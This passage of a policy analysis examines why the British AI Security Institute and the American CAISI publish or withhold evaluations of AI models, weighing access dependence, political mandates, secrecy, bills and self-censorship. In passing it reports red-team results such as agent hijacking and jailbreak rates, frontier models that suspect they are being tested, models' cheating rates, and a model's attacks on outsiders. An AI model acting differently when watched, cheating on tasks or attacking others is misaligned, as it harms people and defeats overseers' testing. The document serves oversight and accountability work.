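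The old rule covered altered findings as well as suppressed ones, which matters for reports on Chinese models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 four weeks after the rule was revised. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the assessment, but Z.ai and its customers no longer have a formal assurance against tampering.

In October, Senator Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the change and named NIST among the agencies whose work the public needs to trust (Wyden, 2026). He argued that biased reports could violate the Information Quality Act, which requires agencies to maintain the quality and objectivity of the information they share with the public. That argument might help someone challenge a distorted report, but it doesn't help when an agency publishes no report at all.

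### AISI's position in British law

AISI has no founding statute. In January 2025 the government promised to give it a statutory basis, but it is still part of a ministry. Ministers can redirect it without a vote in Parliament, which is also how they renamed it. Its published policy commits it to releasing only some of its results.

Because AISI belongs to a government department, Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The act's exemptions resemble the American ones. Officials can withhold trade secrets and information whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, but they must first weigh the public interest in disclosure. They don't have to weigh it in the same way for information a company gave them in confidence.

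The act gives security material even stronger protection by exempting information that comes from, or relates to, certain security bodies, including GCHQ, regardless of the public interest. This exemption could block a request for unpublished results from AISI's harder simulated networks, because AISI consulted GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre on their design. Another exemption covers ongoing research that an authority plans to publish, if early release would cause harm. AISI could therefore often refuse a request for test results, though it chose to publish its results on Zero Energy within weeks.

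Select committees can ask for more than a member of the public can. They take evidence from ministers and officials, and the government normally replies to their reports. The Commons science committee, for example, asked about AISI's tests in 2024. But a committee can't make a minister publish a test result. It relies on the threat of embarrassment, much as AISI does when a developer is slow to fix a problem.

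In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Even if a bill passed, it might not require AISI to publish its test results. If it only established AISI in law, AISI could still choose what to publish. A duty to report to ministers would not ensure publication either, as the end of the public reports on Huawei showed.

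### What members of Congress asked for

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made the clearest request for publication. On 26 June 2026 he wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026).

All the examples of useful research in the letter concern Chinese models. Budd praises CAISI for showing "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compare with American ones, and for exposing flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses can avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". The letter describes American companies as CAISI's partners and doesn't mention that businesses might also want to avoid unsafe American products.

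Within four weeks, CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI. There is no evidence that the letter caused either. But officials could cite both as the kind of work Budd had praised, without having published anything about the weaknesses of an American model.

ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate content to suit the party (Khanna, 2026). In a press release, the committee's Democrats connected this "refusal to publish" with the lack of a permanent director and asked for answers by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP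 Democrats, 2026).

The missing director can't fully explain the lack of a propaganda test, because CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 already had none, and both came out while Chris Fall was running the centre. Still, Khanna had noticed a real change. It's a little odd that the complaint came from a Democrat, since the neglected task was in the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan.

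Five Democratic senators asked mainly about the government's power to restrict American models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark Warner, announced their letter on 4 August, after the administration intervened over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) gives the administration 30 days to explain the standards it uses, in an "unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary". That format would also suit test results, because an agency could publish its conclusion about a model and put the details of an attack in the annex.

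Published standards would let outsiders see what a model has to do before the government restricts it. To show whether a particular model had done it, someone would also have to publish its test results, or at least show them to Congress.

### Bills that would write CAISI into law

The bill that has advanced furthest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte sponsors. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records its introduction on 18 June and its approval by the House science committee on 25 June, but no later step. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

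Under a clause headed "Optional publication" in the bill's text of 16 June, the centre's director "may make any evaluation or assessment" of an American or adversary system "publicly available, as the Director determines appropriate". The director must, however, publish the standards and guidelines that the bill requires the centre to help develop, so the drafters evidently chose not to require publication of test results.

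The clause would let the director, rather than the White House, decide whether to publish a report. An official who wanted to stop one would have to persuade or replace the director. But the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, the bill sets no fixed term, and CAISI lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026. The clause would therefore offer little protection against another order like the one in June.

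Under another clause, information that a developer shares with the centre may not "be made public unless such covered entity or developer provides the Director consent". The bill also exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act and bars any government from using it to regulate the company's related activity.

The bill leaves unclear whether a test result counts as information that the developer shared. Suppose Anthropic lends CAISI an unreleased model and CAISI finds that a jailbreak works 70% of the time. Because Anthropic supplied the model but not the 70% figure, a bold director might publish the figure without asking Anthropic, though a more cautious one would ask first.

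This doubt does not arise for a Chinese model that CAISI downloads. Z.ai gave CAISI nothing in confidence, so CAISI would not need its consent to publish. The clause does not distinguish between countries, but it would reinforce the existing difference in how CAISI treats their models, because it protects companies that cooperate and nearly all of those are American.

The bill would also require a yearly report to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee. The report would cover the centre's budget and goals, compare American and adversary capabilities, and describe new capabilities that might affect national security. It would not have to list the models tested or the flaws found, and the bill doesn't specify whether it would be public.

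The House Science Committee says the substitute text it adopted made "conforming and technical changes". Members added work on agent standards, interpretability, and AI that does AI research. The committee's summary lists no amendment on publication, even though the Journal had reported the halt 16 days before the vote.

Obernolte had already drafted a larger bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have CAISI license private organisations to audit developers. The two proposals differ in how much the public would learn:

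| | AI Security and Innovation Act (June text) | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's own test results | Optional publication | No clause requiring publication |
| Audit results | No audits | Redacted reports on aggregate findings |
| Information from companies | Public only with consent | Public only with consent |
| Developers' own reports | No duty | Due by release, with results of catastrophic-risk assessments |
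| Annual report to two committees | Yes | Yes |
| Expires after | 5 years | 3 years |

The larger draft would require companies to tell the public more, but the government's findings on named models would remain unpublished. Developers would have to report how much they had used outside testers, and would face penalties for knowingly false statements about catastrophic risk. That would make system cards more reliable. It would also write into law the practice of 2025, in which the company described the results and the government supplied, at most, an average. Transformer reported that a provision overriding state AI laws had left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

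A third proposal, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act, would also put CAISI into law, according to Briefly's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). The House committee approved the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act by 29 votes to none on the same day as Obernolte's bill. Under that act, NIST would run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and develop a national database of them. This comes closer to coordinated disclosure than anything in the bills on CAISI itself.

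### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

Mingyan Liu's October 2026 plan for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department choose the federally funded research centres that check the standards behind the government's classified tests. Liu suggests four: parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

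These centres already have secure buildings and government contracts, and restrictions on outside work mean they don't rely on AI developers for money. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The final decision would stay with cleared federal agencies, as it does in the government's scheme for approving cloud services.

The plan would do more to address dependence on AI companies for access than to address political control. A research centre that needs nothing from OpenAI has no reason to soften its findings about the company. But the same centre depends on the Defense Department for its contracts, and would probably keep a finding quiet if the White House wanted it to. The criteria for "trusted partners" that Liu wants NIST to publish would at least show who may receive an early model and why, which the public can't learn now.

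An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), calls for a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. It says safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors they choose. This overlooks AISI, whose findings on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra came from neither. The claim is more accurate for what an American buyer can learn from American institutions.

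### Crash tests

Car safety is one area where the American government publishes its test results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data and shares it with the public, according to ABC News. It tests both American and imported models, and the law requires new cars to show its ratings on their window stickers. Most drivers would find a programme that published crash results only for Chinese cars useless, even if every result was correct.

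The comparison works best for a released product whose faults hurt its own users, such as an agent that attackers can hijack. It works less well elsewhere:

- The car agency can buy a car from a dealer. CAISI needs a developer's help to test a model before release or without its filters.
- A poor crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash, but a published jailbreak helps people who want to misuse the model.
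- A car stays much the same after it leaves the factory. A company can change a chatbot overnight, so a rating needs a version number and may soon be out of date.
- Cars don't normally behave differently because someone is testing them. (Volkswagen's diesel cars did, thanks to software that recognised emissions tests, and it became a scandal.) Some frontier models do suspect that they are in a test, and AISI hasn't found a reliable way round this.

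Unlike either AI institute, the car agency can also set binding standards and order recalls, so publishing test results is only one of its ways to get a fault fixed. Without such powers, an institute needs publicity more and has less protection if a company objects to what it publishes.

### Four possible duties

Legislators who wanted to require openness could ask for anything from a list of names to a full report. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which OpenAI later described, shows the difference:

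| Duty on the institute | What the public would have learned from CAISI |
|---|---|
| List of models tested | CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent |
| Summary after a fixed delay | Attackers could take over a user's agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day |
| Confidential report to a committee | Nothing, though some members of Congress would have known |
| Full publication with redactions | Also the number of attempts, the test conditions and the dates, but not a working attack |

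Even a list of the models CAISI has tested would make it easier to interpret a lack of published results, because outsiders could tell which models it had never tested. The list would also show how many separate models CAISI covered in the "more than 40" evaluations it announced in May 2026. To protect launch plans, CAISI could add each model on the day of its release, or after a year if the model is never released. The list should include refusals, or a company could stay off it by refusing to be tested. One danger is that companies would advertise a place on the list as a seal of approval.

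Buyers would learn much more from a summary if the law specified its contents. Otherwise, an institute could comply by publishing a page like those of September 2025, which contained praise for the collaboration but no description of flaws. A useful summary would include at least the version tested, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts, the success rate and whether the developer had fixed the problem.

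The length of the delay matters a lot because newer models soon replace older ones. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026. A summary due 90 days later would have appeared on 7 September, the same month that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. With a delay of 180 days, it would appear on 6 December and be mostly of historical interest. If the company fixes a flaw sooner, the deadline could run from the date of the fix instead.

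A confidential report to a committee helps its members hold the government to account, though it does not help a business choose a product. After the export controls on Mythos and Fable, members could have compared CAISI's results with the official reasons for taking the models offline. They could also see whether the White House had blocked a report. But the majority party controls a committee's agenda, and members who saw something alarming in a classified report could not repeat it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee partly addresses this by reading secret evidence and publishing reports with the sensitive passages removed.

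Full publication with redactions comes closest to what the two institutes did in 2024, when they published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but concealed the jailbreaks. Officials could, however, redact everything of interest. Obernolte and Trahan's draft requires a company that redacts its safety report to describe what kind of material it removed, justify the removal, and keep the original for five years. The draft does not apply this rule to the government's own reports, but extending it to them would help.

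Cost is an argument against full publication. If CAISI had the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill and spent all of it on 40 evaluations a year, it would have $500,000 for each, including staff and computing. A list would cost almost nothing, and a one-page summary would mostly use figures the testers already had.

### Whether companies would stop cooperating

The main objection to any of these duties is that a developer who expects a critical report might refuse to hand over its next model. The consent clauses in both House proposals suggest their drafters take this worry seriously.

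The evidence so far doesn't suggest that publishing test results makes companies stop cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with both institutes after the joint reports of 2024, and gave AISI special access after its harsh reports of 2026. ABC News reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But the institutes could still choose not to publish, and it is unknown how the companies would behave if publication were automatic.

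A company seems more likely to withhold information than to stop cooperating altogether. It might keep providing models but stop sharing its list of known weaknesses or the scores its filters give to each attack. The testers would then find fewer flaws, and nobody outside would notice. A duty to publish the institute's results that left the company's own documents confidential would reduce this risk. The House bill could do this by stating that the centre's measurements are not information "shared" by the developer.

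A legal duty to publish would arguably also make it easier for the institutes to be frank. When officials choose whether to publish, a company can blame them for the decision or press for an exception. A fixed rule would leave less to argue about and would apply to the company's rivals as well. If the list of tested models also named developers that refused testing, a developer that withdrew would have to explain to customers why it was listed without a test.

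Making access compulsory would resolve the conflict between publishing results and keeping early access to models, but neither government is close to doing so, and the House bill gives CAISI no regulatory power. A duty to publish that covered only open models and released products could avoid the conflict, because the institutes don't need permission to test those. CAISI could publish hijacking rates for gpt-oss now without putting its early access to OpenAI's models at legal risk, though OpenAI might object.

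## Testing the explanations against the cases

At least six explanations could account for what the two institutes publish and what they leave out. They overlap, and several may be true, but they lead to different predictions. The most useful cases are pairs in which one possible cause stays the same while the published results differ.

### Six explanations and their predictions

If dependence on access affects what the institutes publish, an institute will go easy on companies it needs and be blunt about the rest. Neither institute says that it does this. But AISI says in *Early lessons* that the legitimacy of outside testers comes partly from their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", and needing a company's next model is such a conflict. A government tester may also need companies' support. In early 2025 the American institute was expecting cuts by DOGE, Elon Musk's government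 cost-cutting team. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits its survival partly to support from the tech industry. An office with that history has a reason to please companies even when it tests a model that anyone can download.

The political explanation is that the institutes publish what their mandates call for, and that their publications change when the mandates do. Hartford explains the DeepSeek evaluation this way. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission, economic growth, could conflict with the centre's work on safety. If the political explanation is right, CAISI will report on adversaries' models but not on American or allied ones, while AISI, which is instructed to test models from any country, will show no such split.

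White House officials are the main advocates of secrecy on national-security grounds. If national security explains what the institutes publish, results that could help attackers should have stopped appearing once models became dangerous enough, while harmless findings kept coming out. Some tests clearly should be kept secret. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave CNN the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

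The repair explanation comes from the institutes themselves, including the AI Security Institute, which says its safeguards work is partly meant to help developers. An institute with that purpose should keep a flaw private until the developer has fixed it. It should have no reason to hide the flaw after that, or to wait when nobody can fix it, as when a model's weights have already been released.

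The most innocent explanation is that testers write about Chinese models because their open weights make them easy to download. Officials don't seem to have offered this explanation. If it is right, the same testers should also write about American models that are equally easy to download.

Finally, American models may be safer. Lutnick came close to this view in the CAISI press release on DeepSeek, which presents the Chinese models' weaknesses as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Real differences in safety would explain harsh reports on bad models and mild reports on good ones, but they wouldn't explain why there are no reports on the good ones.

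### The same companies, two institutes

In 2026 both institutes had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and both tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. AISI published five reports on named models from the two companies, most of them unflattering. CAISI published no stand-alone report on any of the companies' models. Because both institutes were dealing with the same models, neither the models' safety nor their closed weights can explain this difference.

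The institutes' dependence on developers for access to models doesn't explain it well either. AISI was probably more at risk of losing access, since the British government has little leverage over American developers. CAISI's parent department took Anthropic's best models offline in June, so a company would hesitate to deny CAISI access.

The comparison also weakens the argument that the Americans had to stay silent because the capabilities were dangerous. AISI published results on breaking into company networks, one of the most sensitive subjects, after consulting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the design of the tests. The US government may have testing methods to protect that Britain lacks, but Britain is a close ally facing the same criminals and foreign spies, and it still decided it could publish.

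The institutes also differ in money and staff. AISI has £66 million a year. CAISI has less than $15 million and roughly 30 staff, about a third as many as AISI, according to Gold. That could easily explain why CAISI publishes less, but it still had enough staff to produce three reports on Chinese models in 2026 and a joint one with AISI.

Nationality is harder to rule out as an explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic are foreign companies to AISI, which has not published a comparably critical report on a named model from Google DeepMind, its only home developer. AISI's reports so far don't show whether it is frank about all developers or only foreign ones.

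### The same institute before and after 2025

The American institute relies on voluntary access now, as it did in November 2024 when it reported how badly Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards had performed. That reliance alone therefore doesn't stop it from publishing unfavorable results. The terms of access have since changed, as Axios reported. If the new terms restrict publication, the companies may have asked for that, but the government said it renegotiated them to match its own directives and the AI Action Plan.

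The timing doesn't support the best argument for treating the two periods differently, which is that models had become far more capable by 2026. The institute published its last full report on an American model in December 2024, a month before Trump took office, and Mythos Preview did not appear until April 2026. Fear of Mythos can't explain why CAISI published no such report in the 16 months in between.

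Fixing flaws privately doesn't explain those months either, because CAISI only linked to the companies' posts even after OpenAI had fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

The change of administration fits the timing better, and an episode from May 2026 also supports that explanation. Anonymous sources told CNN that the White House had CAISI delete its announcement of three new testing agreements because it would conflict with a planned executive order. Gold adds that CAISI then had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies. The deleted page named the companies and described how the testing worked but gave no test results, so keeping dangerous information from attackers wouldn't have required its removal. A fight over who was in charge of AI policy might explain the deletion. Whatever the exact instruction was, it either had exceptions or didn't last, because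 CAISI was publishing on Chinese models again by July.

The starting point for this comparison is weak, however. Two reports in a month are too few to establish a practice, and the American institute wrote both with AISI. It has never published a full evaluation of an American model without AISI. The British may have pushed for publication in 2024, although AISI usually left out the models' names at the time.

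### American weights that anyone can download

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). CAISI could therefore test the model without anyone's consent, but it did so only as a comparison in its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's list of CAISI publications has no separate report on gpt-oss. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, but there is no sign of a gpt-oss report elsewhere.

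Lack of public interest is a poor explanation for the absence of a CAISI report on gpt-oss. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI compared how often people had downloaded three models from Hugging Face in the first month after release. Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, yet CAISI wrote reports on the two less popular models. A report on gpt-oss would not have taken much work either, because CAISI had already run many of the tests.

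The need for consent therefore can't explain this gap. CAISI's broader dependence on OpenAI still could, because CAISI needs the company's goodwill for access to its closed models and might not want to embarrass it over an open one.

Meta provides a check on that idea because it has released the weights of its Llama models and was not among the five companies whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May 2026. CAISI had no announced access to lose by criticising Llama, yet NIST's list has no report on it. The list also has no report on Mistral, which is based in France, a country that Washington does not treat as an adversary. Both absences fit a mandate that singles out adversaries' systems.

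CAISI could reply that it reports on the most capable open models, which have lately been Chinese. That is a fair answer for 2026, when AISI's July study of open models also tested only Chinese ones, though no minister had told it to. The answer is weaker for 2025, when CAISI reported on R1 eight months after its release but published no separate report on gpt-oss, which was less than two months old. The lack of a gpt-oss report is good evidence against the consent explanation but only moderate evidence for the political one.

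### Kimi K3 and Huawei

The two institutes assessed Kimi K3 before anyone could download its weights, so being able to use a model is evidently enough to test it and publish the results. The same should be true of any American model on general sale. CAISI could open a customer account, try to hijack agents built on the model and publish the success rate. It would be testing the model with its filters on, as customers get it.

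Closed weights therefore explain why CAISI needs a developer's help to test unreleased models, but not why it has published nothing separate on released ones. A developer could still close a tester's account or forbid such tests in its terms of use. Moonshot had less reason to obstruct testers because it had promised to release the weights within days.

Britain's Huawei centre is the hardest case for access dependence to explain, because Huawei supplied the code and the money and employed the staff, yet the published reports became severe. The first few reports were mild, which fits access dependence, but the evaluators did not yet know how widespread the problems were, and that may explain the mildness just as well.

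The Huawei evaluators had to report every year, and the company badly needed British approval. AISI and CAISI have neither protection. British officials also already distrusted Huawei, a Chinese company. The case shows that a dependent evaluator can be frank, but not that it would be as frank about a company its government likes.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "fits" means that the explanation would have predicted the outcome, and "against" means that it would have predicted a different one. A dash means that it predicts little either way.

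| Case | Access | Mandate | Secrecy | Repair | Open weights | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Against | – | Fits | – | Against | Fits |
| CAISI gives no account of the repaired ChatGPT Agent flaws, 2025 | Fits | Fits | Against | Against | Fits | Against |
| No CAISI report on gpt-oss | Fits | Fits | Against | Against | Against | – |
| No CAISI report on Llama | Against | Fits | Against | Against | Against | – |
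| Kimi K3 assessed before its weights were out | Fits | Fits | – | Against | Against | – |
| Mythos Preview's exploit score in the GLM-5.2 report | – | Fits | Against | – | – | – |
| No propaganda tests in CAISI's 2026 reports | – | Against | – | – | – | – |
| AISI's reports on named American models, 2026 | Against | – | Against | – | Against | Fits |
| Severe reports on Huawei | Against | Fits | – | Against | Against | – |

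Counting the entries in each column would be a mistake, because the cases aren't independent and some are much better evidence than others. The value of the Llama entry, for example, depends on the assumption that CAISI would otherwise have considered Llama worth a report.

The political explanation fits the cases best partly because, once an institute has published something, it is easy to find a matching line in its mandate. A fairer test uses a specific instruction that came before the publications, such as the Action Plan's request for evaluations of censorship in Chinese models. CAISI followed that instruction twice in 2025, then published three reports in 2026 without a propaganda test. Either the written mandate matters less than the table suggests, or officials gave newer, unpublished instructions.

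None of the six explanations accounts well for AISI's move towards naming companies. In December 2025 it was still writing about "Model A" and "Model B", but by July 2026 it was comparing the cheating rates of OpenAI and Anthropic models and naming both companies. Its published mandate had not changed, and it needed the companies as much as before. The models had become more dangerous, which should have made AISI more guarded if the secrecy explanation were right. The models' worse behaviour gave AISI more to report, but it had already found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested and had not named those systems.

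### A month when access was at risk

Published reports can't show how a company would react if an institute went too far. The closest thing to a test came on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, four weeks after AISI had described Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. Citing the Financial Times, it adds that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic had not explained the decision.

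Several facts count against punishment as the explanation, even though the sequence of events suggests it. AISI's incident report had also named an OpenAI model, though for far fewer attacks, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. On 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had reviewed cyber incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A company trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to offer that. British officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, not a reprisal.

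Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) then reported that the White House was asking both companies to delay giving their models to British testers, because it wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access, which supported the Telegraph's report of a reversal. He was "very confident" about testing the latest models but more cautious about whether the deal would last. He said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Next Web, *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

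This makes it harder to separate concerns about access from political ones. AISI could lose access to a model because it offended the developer or because Washington objected, and an official in London might tone down the same paragraph for either reason. But AISI published its critical report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after the request became public and two weeks before Narayan's announcement. If the threat to its access had made AISI timid, it would likely have delayed that report.

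### Why self-censorship is hard to see

Self-censorship means softening, delaying or dropping a finding, without being asked to, because of how someone might react. An order can leave witnesses, as the June 2026 instruction to CAISI did, but self-censorship may leave none. Researchers who pick a milder word usually also have a respectable reason, and may sincerely believe it was their only reason.

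A team can also protect a developer before testing starts, through its choice of tests. AISI says that independence matters in choosing which risks to test for. Suppose a team has time for only three of five possible tests on a new model, and expects two of the five to embarrass the developer. If it runs the other three, every number it publishes will be correct. Nobody will have changed a draft, and a request for the team's records will find no suppressed result, because the two embarrassing tests were never run.

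CAISI published no stand-alone report on an American model in its first year under its new name. The first known instruction to keep quiet came in May 2026, 11 months into that year. Before then, the staff may have guessed what their superiors wanted, been quietly told, or decided that private work with the companies did more good. The public record would be the same in each case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

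The people who could best settle the question have reasons not to talk. The two former officials in the ABC News story about CAISI's informal channel to the White House stayed anonymous to protect current staff, and did not say that anyone had altered a finding. The sources on the deleted web page and the June order were also anonymous, and described instructions from higher up.

A former State Department official gave the most direct testimony about a delayed result. It concerned a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, and the official blamed indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders. Such indecision can evidently hold up a report even when no American company would object to its publication.

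No current or former employee of either institute appears to have said publicly that they toned down a finding to please a developer. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because someone who insists on anonymity to describe a reporting line is unlikely to volunteer a more damaging story about their colleagues.

The companies say only friendly things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened a week before the Journal reported the halt to publication. Such statements give the institutes some protection, because they make it awkward for either company to abandon testing later. But a company that valued its testers mainly for their discretion would say the same. While asking for more publication, Budd praised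 NIST's experts as "a trusted resource" for top American developers, a reputation that a scathing report could damage.

Outsiders can look for self-censorship without relying on an institute to admit it. A second group can read the same raw records, as METR can with the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks. The institute can also commit to its tests in advance. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it had any results. If it published such a list before testing an American model, anyone could see which results it later didn't publish.
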